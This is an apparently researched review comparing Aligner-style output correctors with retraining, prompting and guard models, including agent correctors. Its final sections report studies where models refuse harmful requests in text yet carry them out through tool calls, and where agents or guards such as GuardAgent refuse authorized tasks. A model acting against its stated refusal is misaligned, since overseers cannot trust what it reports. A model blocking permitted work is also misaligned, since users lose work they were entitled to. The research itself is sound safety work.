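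The comparison with the original Aligner is also doubtful. The table in *Stream Aligner* gives Aligner 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness, and the introduction identifies the model as Aligner-7B. But Ji and colleagues reported the same figures for Aligner-2B on HarmfulQA. Lou and colleagues took their test questions from BeaverTails according to the main text, or from PKU-SafeRLHF according to the appendix, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same questions. Even if we accept the comparison, Stream Aligner is ahead on helpfulness only up to round 8.

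In the variant, Lou and colleagues stopped correcting after a set number of rounds and generated the rest of the answer in one go. One round gave a 40.5% lead in helpfulness and a 10.0% lead in harmlessness. Helpfulness peaked at 54.3%, lower than with the main method, but harmlessness was negative in only one round. They kept sentence-by-sentence correction as the main method because the variant needs more computation and its final results are similar. The variant looks at least as good for someone who cares about safety from the first sentence, though its harmlessness scores are just as noisy.

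### Mathematics

The mathematics results are easier to interpret because each answer is either right or wrong. With an 8B corrector, Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy rose 3.5 percentage points from a baseline of 47%, a gain of about 25 of the 700 test questions. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many answers changed, which Lou and colleagues don't report. The gain would be statistically significant if the corrector fixed 60 wrong answers and spoiled 35 right ones, but not quite significant if it fixed 100 and spoiled 75.

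| Upstream model | Corrector | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2B | 6.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 11.3 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8B | 3.5 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 15 rounds | 3.6 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 20 rounds | 4.1 |

Lou and colleagues argue that the method draws out knowledge already in the upstream model, so the corrector needs little of its own. This fits the results for the 70B upstream model, where a 70B corrector did hardly better than an 8B one. It fits less well with the results for the 8B upstream model, where the 8B corrector gained nearly twice as much as the 2B one, though it also took about twice as long. A 0.5B corrector also helped, but less. Without knowing how many problems each corrector could solve alone, we can't tell how much of the 11.3 points comes from the upstream model's knowledge and how much from the corrector's.

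The best evidence that correcting one sentence at a time fixes the second fault comes from comparing it directly with correcting whole answers. Lou and colleagues reproduced Aligner for mathematics, with Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream model, and found that a 2B Stream Aligner did about as well as a 70B Aligner. Stream Aligner also beat proxy-tuning, which shifts a large model's token probabilities by the difference between a small model's probabilities before and after training.

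The paper also compares Stream Aligner with retraining the model. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, DPO raised it by 0.3, and Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. All three methods used the same prompts, but only Stream Aligner used a second model to help produce the answers. The mathematics training set was also small, so these results are weak evidence about what SFT or DPO could achieve with more data.

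### Speed and limits

With the same upstream model and correctors of equal size, Stream Aligner took 80% as long per token as Aligner. The wait for the first token differed more, and was ten times as long with Aligner. We would expect roughly this ratio for a ten-sentence answer, because Stream Aligner can show its first sentence before the other nine are written.

The reader may still notice pauses later on, since the upstream model must wait for each correction before continuing. A developer using the upstream model through an API also has to send a new request for every sentence, and should time complete answers in their own setup before relying on the 0.80 figure.

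Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the second model still adds computation to every answer, that the method needs fairly good training data, and that a small corrector struggles with very difficult questions unlike those it was trained on. They tested the method only on mathematics and on general questions about helpfulness and harm.

### Correcting agents before they act

Later researchers have used much the same loop for *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. An agent typically writes a short "thought" about what to do next, acts, and reads the result. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Jiang, Pan and Yang, 2025) introduced Thought-Aligner, a small model that corrects the thought before the agent uses it to choose an action. In their slides for the 2026 version, Jiang and colleagues report that safety improved by 23% and helpfulness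 by 5%, and that the 1.5B corrector adds less than a tenth of a second.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B corrector for the same position in the loop and tested it on much newer models. Yaodong Yang, one of the group, also worked on Aligner and Stream Aligner. The group wanted to correct two opposite faults: refusing a task that looks risky but is authorized, and carrying out one that looks routine but isn't. They built matched versions of the same task to measure both.

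Across ten setups, the corrector raised the completion rate for authorized tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 points, and the blocking rate for unauthorized tasks that looked routine by 5.4. On its own, GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the authorized tasks. With the corrector, it completed 57.8% and still blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized ones, but its safety score over all four versions of the tasks fell by 3.9 points. The weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, rose only from 4.6% to 10.6% on the authorized tasks, so a corrector can't make up for an agent that can't do the tasks.

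Yang and colleagues also tested the same 14B model without the special training, a check that the Stream Aligner experiments lack. With GPT-5.5, the untrained corrector raised completion to 46.7%, but blocking fell to 87.6%. Well over half of the gain in completion came simply from having a second model rewrite the thoughts. Training added another 11 points to completion and restored the blocking rate.

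### Checking without rewriting

A developer who mainly wants to stop harmful text may not need a corrector for every sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B model that only judges whether the answer so far is safe. The user sees each sentence only after it passes this check, which runs while the upstream model writes the next one. On five safety benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

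Stream Aligner can't overlap the two models' work so easily, because if the corrector rewrites a sentence, anything the upstream model has written after the old version may no longer fit. A developer could combine the two approaches by running a guard alongside the upstream model and calling the corrector only when the guard flags a sentence. Most sentences would then pass without the extra delay, but the corrector would no longer improve harmless sentences that are unhelpful or wrong.

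## When to use Aligner instead of retraining the model

A developer who can reach a model only through an API often can't retrain it, but can still use Aligner to correct its answers. With an open model, the developer can do either. Ji and colleagues argue that training a corrector takes much less compute than retraining the model and works at least as well.

### Training cost

According to Ji and colleagues, DPO on a 70B model needs 11.25 times the resources of training Aligner-7B, and RLHF needs 22.5 times. For a 7B model, the ratios are 1.125 and 2.25. They don't show the calculation, but a reconstruction gives exactly these ratios if "resources" means the memory that holds the models during training.

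*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing memory use in training, counts 16 bytes for each trained parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to adjust it) and 12 for the optimizer's records. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. A frozen parameter needs only its own 2 bytes. Aligner trains one model, and DPO trains one and keeps a frozen copy of it. RLHF trains two models, the language model and a *critic* that predicts the reward, and keeps two frozen ones, the reward model and a copy of the starting model.

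| Method | Bytes per parameter | Ratio at equal size | Memory for a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner-7B | 16 | 1 | 112 GB |
| DPO | 16 + 2 = 18 | 1.125 | 1,260 GB |
| RLHF | 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 | 2.25 | 2,520 GB |

The corrector stays at 7B parameters whatever the size of the upstream model, so the ratio of the resources needed for retraining to those needed for Aligner is ten times higher for a 70B upstream model than for a 7B one. Most of Aligner's advantage therefore comes from training a smaller model.

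Training time depends on more than memory. During RLHF the model has to keep writing new answers, which is slow, whereas DPO uses stored ones (*Large Language Models*, 2026). For DPO, a rough count of the computation gives a similar ratio to the one for memory. Suppose running a model over an answer takes 1 unit of computation and working out the adjustments takes 2 more. DPO does both for two answers and also runs the frozen copy over them, which takes 8 units in total. The corrector processes a draft and a correction, which would take 6 units at full size but takes 0.6 because the corrector is a tenth of the size. DPO therefore needs about 13 times as much computation per example.

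The ratios also assume that the developer retrains every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the model and trains small added matrices, usually with less than 1% as many parameters. For a 70B model, the frozen weights take about 140 GB and the rest takes 11 GB. DPO needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the starting model. The total, 151 GB, is only 1.35 times what Aligner-7B needs. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites research from Thinking Machines Lab showing that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

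A developer could also train the corrector with LoRA, which would take about 15 GB and restore the tenfold difference in memory. But the 151 GB needed to retrain a 70B model with LoRA fits easily on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, while full DPO on the same model does not. For a developer with such a server, LoRA removes the main obstacle to retraining.

### Quality

Ji and colleagues compared Aligner directly with retraining on Alpaca-7B. They retrained the model with each method, then compared its answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B after correction. These are Aligner's net win rates, in percent:

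| Training data | Over RLHF, helpful | Over RLHF, harmless | Over DPO, helpful | Over DPO, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own triples | 24.4 | 21.9 | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.7 | 8.8 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 9.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 30.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 25.5 | 13.1 | 27.2 | 6.1 |

Aligner led SFT by 23.1% on helpfulness and 0.4% on harmlessness, in a comparison that used only the triples. It did not lose any comparison, although a few of its leads are too small to be meaningful.

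The comparison favors Aligner in some ways. The corrected system uses two models for every answer, while the retrained one uses only one. The 7B and 13B correctors also start from Llama 2, while Alpaca-7B is built on the original Llama, so some of the gain may come from a better base model. The learning rate for SFT, which sets the size of each adjustment, was a twentieth of the corrector's. Even allowing for its smaller batches, the SFT model may have learned less from the same data.

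The bigger problem is that this test used a 7B model, for which Aligner needs only 11% less memory than DPO. The elevenfold saving applies to a 70B model, and Ji and colleagues didn't compare Aligner with DPO or RLHF at that size. To justify the headline claim, a 7B corrector would have to improve a 70B model about as much as retraining it would.

The closest test comes from *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at People's Daily Online and the University of Science and Technology of China. They trained small Aligner-style correctors on HH-RLHF for two larger models. GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, where 50% means equally good.

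| System | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 58.6 | 65.3 |
| The same with a 1B corrector | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| A 1B model after DPO, alone | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after SFT | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| The same with a 3B corrector | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| A 3B model after DPO, alone | 62.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after DPO | 74.5 | 71.4 |

Retraining the large model with DPO worked clearly better than adding a corrector, and the correctors made the answers slightly or considerably worse. Even a small model trained with DPO and answering alone scored higher than the large model with a corrector of the same size as the small model.

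The researchers were promoting a rival method, and they trained the correctors on preference pairs, which suit Aligner less well than triples. The damage also depended on the judge, with the 1B corrector lowering the Llama model's harmlessness score by 16 points under GPT-4 but only 2 under Qwen2.5-72B. Still, Ji and colleagues' correctors did well on the same dataset when the upstream model had 7B parameters. The training savings are large when the corrector is much smaller than its upstream model, but such a corrector may not write well enough.

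Retraining can also damage skills a model already has. Ji and colleagues checked whether correction does the same and found small average gains from Aligner-7B: 2.9% on programming problems, 1.9% on general knowledge and 5.8% on mathematics. For GPT-4, the gain in mathematics was 0.1%. They didn't run the retrained models on these tests, so the results suggest that Aligner preserves these skills but don't show that it does so better than DPO or RLHF.

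### Running cost

Retraining costs nothing extra once it is finished, but a corrector has to process every answer. The computation for reading or writing a token is roughly proportional to a model's size. Call the cost of one token for a 7B model 1 unit, so that a 70B model costs 10. For a 200-token answer, leaving out the question:

- A 70B upstream model spends 2,000 units writing the answer. The 7B corrector spends 200 reading it and 200 rewriting it, which adds 20%.
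- A 7B upstream model spends only 200 units, so the same corrector adds 200%.

Dividing the extra compute needed for retraining by these 400 units gives the number of answers after which retraining takes less compute overall. Suppose the developer has 50,000 pairs of 200-token answers and goes through them three times, as Ji and colleagues did. By the count above, DPO on a 70B model takes 16,000 units per pair and training the corrector takes 1,200. The difference over all of training is about 2.2 billion units, which equals the corrector's extra compute for 5.5 million answers. The number drops to about 4 million with LoRA on the 70B model, and to only 150,000 for a 7B model without LoRA.

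A service that gives 100,000 answers a day would pass 5.5 million answers in under two months, while one that gives 10,000 a day would take a year and a half. These estimates are based on computation, not prices. Retraining with DPO would probably start to save money sooner, because GPUs are less efficient when generating text one token at a time than when training a model. RLHF would take longer than DPO to save money.

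The balance shifts toward Aligner if the developer often replaces the upstream model, because each new model has to be retrained, while the same corrector can be kept if tests show it still helps. A team that switches models every month would have to generate about 6 million answers a month before DPO became cheaper. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar reusable corrector on ten models and reported using up to 93.63% fewer GPU training hours than earlier methods.

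Correctors can also follow new instructions without retraining. Users of MetaAligner change its goals by describing them in the prompt. When Ji and colleagues told their corrector to focus on helpfulness, its corrections of GPT-4's answers beat its ordinary ones by 21.7%. A similar instruction about harmlessness made almost no difference (0.2%).

### Asking the upstream model to revise or try again

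The upstream model can also revise its own answers, which requires no training. Ji and colleagues tried two versions. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of asking a model to revise its answers according to written principles. Anthropic used such revisions for training, but here they went straight to the user. In the other, *self-critique*, the model first criticizes its answer and then improves it. These are net win rates over the original answers, in percent:

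| Upstream model | Constitutional prompts: helpful / harmless | Self-critique: helpful / harmless | Aligner-7B: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0 / 9.7 | 26.6 / 15.3 | 17.5 / 26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | 20.0 / 24.1 | 30.1 / 14.4 | 36.6 / 58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 5.0 / 7.7 | 12.8 / −11.6 | 15.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5 / 27.4 | 15.0 / 11.1 | 17.8 / 19.5 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner improves helpfulness and safety more than prompting a model to revise its own answers. But both kinds of prompting made GPT-4's answers more helpful than Aligner did, and constitutional prompts made Llama2-13B-Chat's answers safer than Aligner did. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, gained more from revising its own work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it makes sense to try asking the upstream model to revise its answers before adding a corrector.

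Self-revision takes more computation than a separate corrector when the upstream model is large. If a 70B model writes a 100-token critique and a new 200-token answer, it adds 150% to the computation, while a 7B corrector adds 20%. With a 7B upstream model, self-revision still adds 150%, but the corrector adds 200%.

In *best-of-N*, the upstream model writes several answers and a scoring method picks one. *Beam search* builds several partial answers at once and continues the most probable ones. Ji and colleagues found that, on eight open models and the two harm datasets, Aligner beat the best of five answers by an average of 13.4% for helpfulness and 15.9% for harmlessness, and beat beam search by 25.9% and 20.1%.

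The best-of-N results look doubtful, however. With a good scoring method, the best of ten answers should be at least as good as the best of five, so Aligner's lead shouldn't grow, but it grew slightly on all seven measures. On TruthfulQA, Aligner led the best of five by 19.8%, but it led the same models' ordinary answers by only 5% to 8%, depending on the corrector's size. Picking from five answers therefore seems to have produced less truthful answers. Ji and colleagues don't describe the scoring method, and it was probably a poor one, so a developer with a good reward model might get much better results from best-of-N. Best-of-five would still add at least 400% to the computation.

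### Correctors inside the upstream model

In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Campbell, Abbas and colleagues at IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz built correctors as LoRA adapters on the upstream model. They wanted to avoid running a separate model that has to reread the whole conversation.

When a language model processes a token, it stores intermediate results in a cache for later use. An ordinary adapter changes how the model processes every token, so it can't use the unmodified model's cache. Campbell and colleagues used activated LoRA, an adapter that takes effect only after a special sequence of tokens. The model processes everything before that sequence as usual, so the corrector can start from the existing cache. As conversations grew longer, the delay before the corrector's first token stayed constant, whereas with ordinary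 LoRA it increased.

Another adapter, the *router*, first checks whether the answer is harmful and, if so, picks one of six correctors to fix it, such as the one for violence or the one for social bias. A harmless answer goes to the user unchanged. The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It can send an answer to only one corrector, so an answer that is both violent and biased gets one kind of correction.

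The upstream model itself writes the correction, so skipping the second reading doesn't always save computation. With a 70B model, a 200-token rewrite adds 100% to the computation, five times as much as a separate 7B corrector adds. The router makes up for this if most answers are harmless. If it flags one in ten, the average increase falls to about 10%. The method needs the upstream model's weights, and the adapters lose their speed advantage when they correct another model's answers. It therefore suits developers who could also retrain the model but want to add or remove corrections separately.

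Campbell and colleagues trained the correctors on Granite 3.3 models with 2B and 8B parameters, and two other language models judged the results. The same Granite models did about as well without this training, when they were only prompted to correct the answer. The training data may partly explain this, because the "corrections" were often separately written safe answers to the same question. But the result also suggests that recent small models can already make this kind of correction. Before collecting thousands of triples, a developer should test how well a prompt alone works.

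### Using corrected answers as training data

A corrector can also help retrain the upstream model. The model answers a set of questions, the corrector improves the answers, and the developer trains the model on the corrected answers. Afterward the model can answer without the corrector, so the developer no longer has to run both.

Ji and colleagues tried using Aligner's corrections to address a problem with repeated RLHF. The preference data may contain answers quite unlike the current model's, so the reward model scores the current model's answers inaccurately, and the errors build up over several rounds. Corrections of the model's own answers stay closer to what it writes. The group ran three rounds of ordinary RLHF and DPO on Alpaca2-7B, a Llama 2 model trained on the Alpaca data, using the PKU-SafeRLHF preference data. They then trained correctors on the same data and used the corrections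 to retrain the model. Both safety and helpfulness improved over the rounds with the corrections, while the ordinary method improved helpfulness but left the answers unsafe.

In a second experiment, models of three sizes were trained on about 50,000 corrected answers. The table shows the percentage net win rates over each model's original answers, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Model | Training | Helpful | Harmless |
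|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SFT | 14.0 | 63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9 | 62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3 | 57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | SFT | 28.4 | 59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | 21.6 | 43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6 | 68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | SFT | 8.2 | 61.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Aligner's corrections worked at every model size tested. On Alpaca-7B, it improved safety slightly more than running Aligner-7B on every answer (63.7% against 58.9%), but improved helpfulness less than half as much (14.0% against 36.6%). A developer could therefore start by running Aligner on live answers, save the corrections, and fine-tune the model on them once there are enough users to justify it.

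RLHF and DPO made Alpaca-7B much less helpful, because the model learned to give cautious answers with little content. Ji and colleagues suggest that training a reward model first and the language model second adds noise, but that can't explain why DPO, which has no separate reward model, did even worse. The corrections may have differed from the drafts mainly in being safer, so that preference training pushed the model too far toward caution. The results are also hard to reconcile with the three-round experiment, where RLHF and DPO on corrected answers made a similar model more helpful.

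Ji and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong* training, a term from a 2023 OpenAI experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. That experiment was meant to imitate a future in which humans have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In Ji and colleagues' version, the weak corrector is meant to improve the strong model's own answers. But according to the notes to their results, the drafts came from Alpaca-7B for all three sizes, so the 70B model learned from corrected versions of a small model's answers rather than its own.

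It's also debatable how weak the supervision was, because much of the corrector's training data came from GPT-4. OpenAI's weak models had also learned from correct labels, so good training data doesn't by itself rule out a weak supervisor. But when humans supervise a system more capable than any other, they will have no stronger model to write the corrections. A better test would be to train the corrector only on the human corrections, about 13,500 of the 50,000 triples, and see whether it still improved a 70B model.

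### Outputs that don't pass through the corrector

The upstream model stays unchanged unless the developer also trains it on the corrections. Anyone who obtains its weights, and any internal program that calls it directly, will get the uncorrected answers. The application also has to store the corrected answer in the conversation history; otherwise, the faulty draft will be part of the model's input for the next reply.

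Agents are a more serious gap because they act through *tool calls*, such as a command to send an email or delete a file. A corrector that edits only the text for the user doesn't change those commands. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool call. They still counted 219 such cases when the instructions stressed safety. A corrector might leave such a refusal unchanged because the text looks safe.

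Retraining doesn't automatically solve this either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports similar failures across 2,304 prompts, with models acting unsafely on up to 66% of the requests they refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five. Training a model to refuse more reliably in chat may therefore do little to make its actions safer.

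A developer can check an agent's tool calls directly, but this tends to block legitimate work too. In the AgentBoundary experiments, Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, which writes a small program to check an agent's actions. With GuardAgent, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.9% of the unauthorized tasks that looked routine, but completed only 18.2% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, fewer than with no safeguard. Correcting the agent's thoughts raised the completion rate, which makes it the more promising way to extend Aligner's approach to agents.
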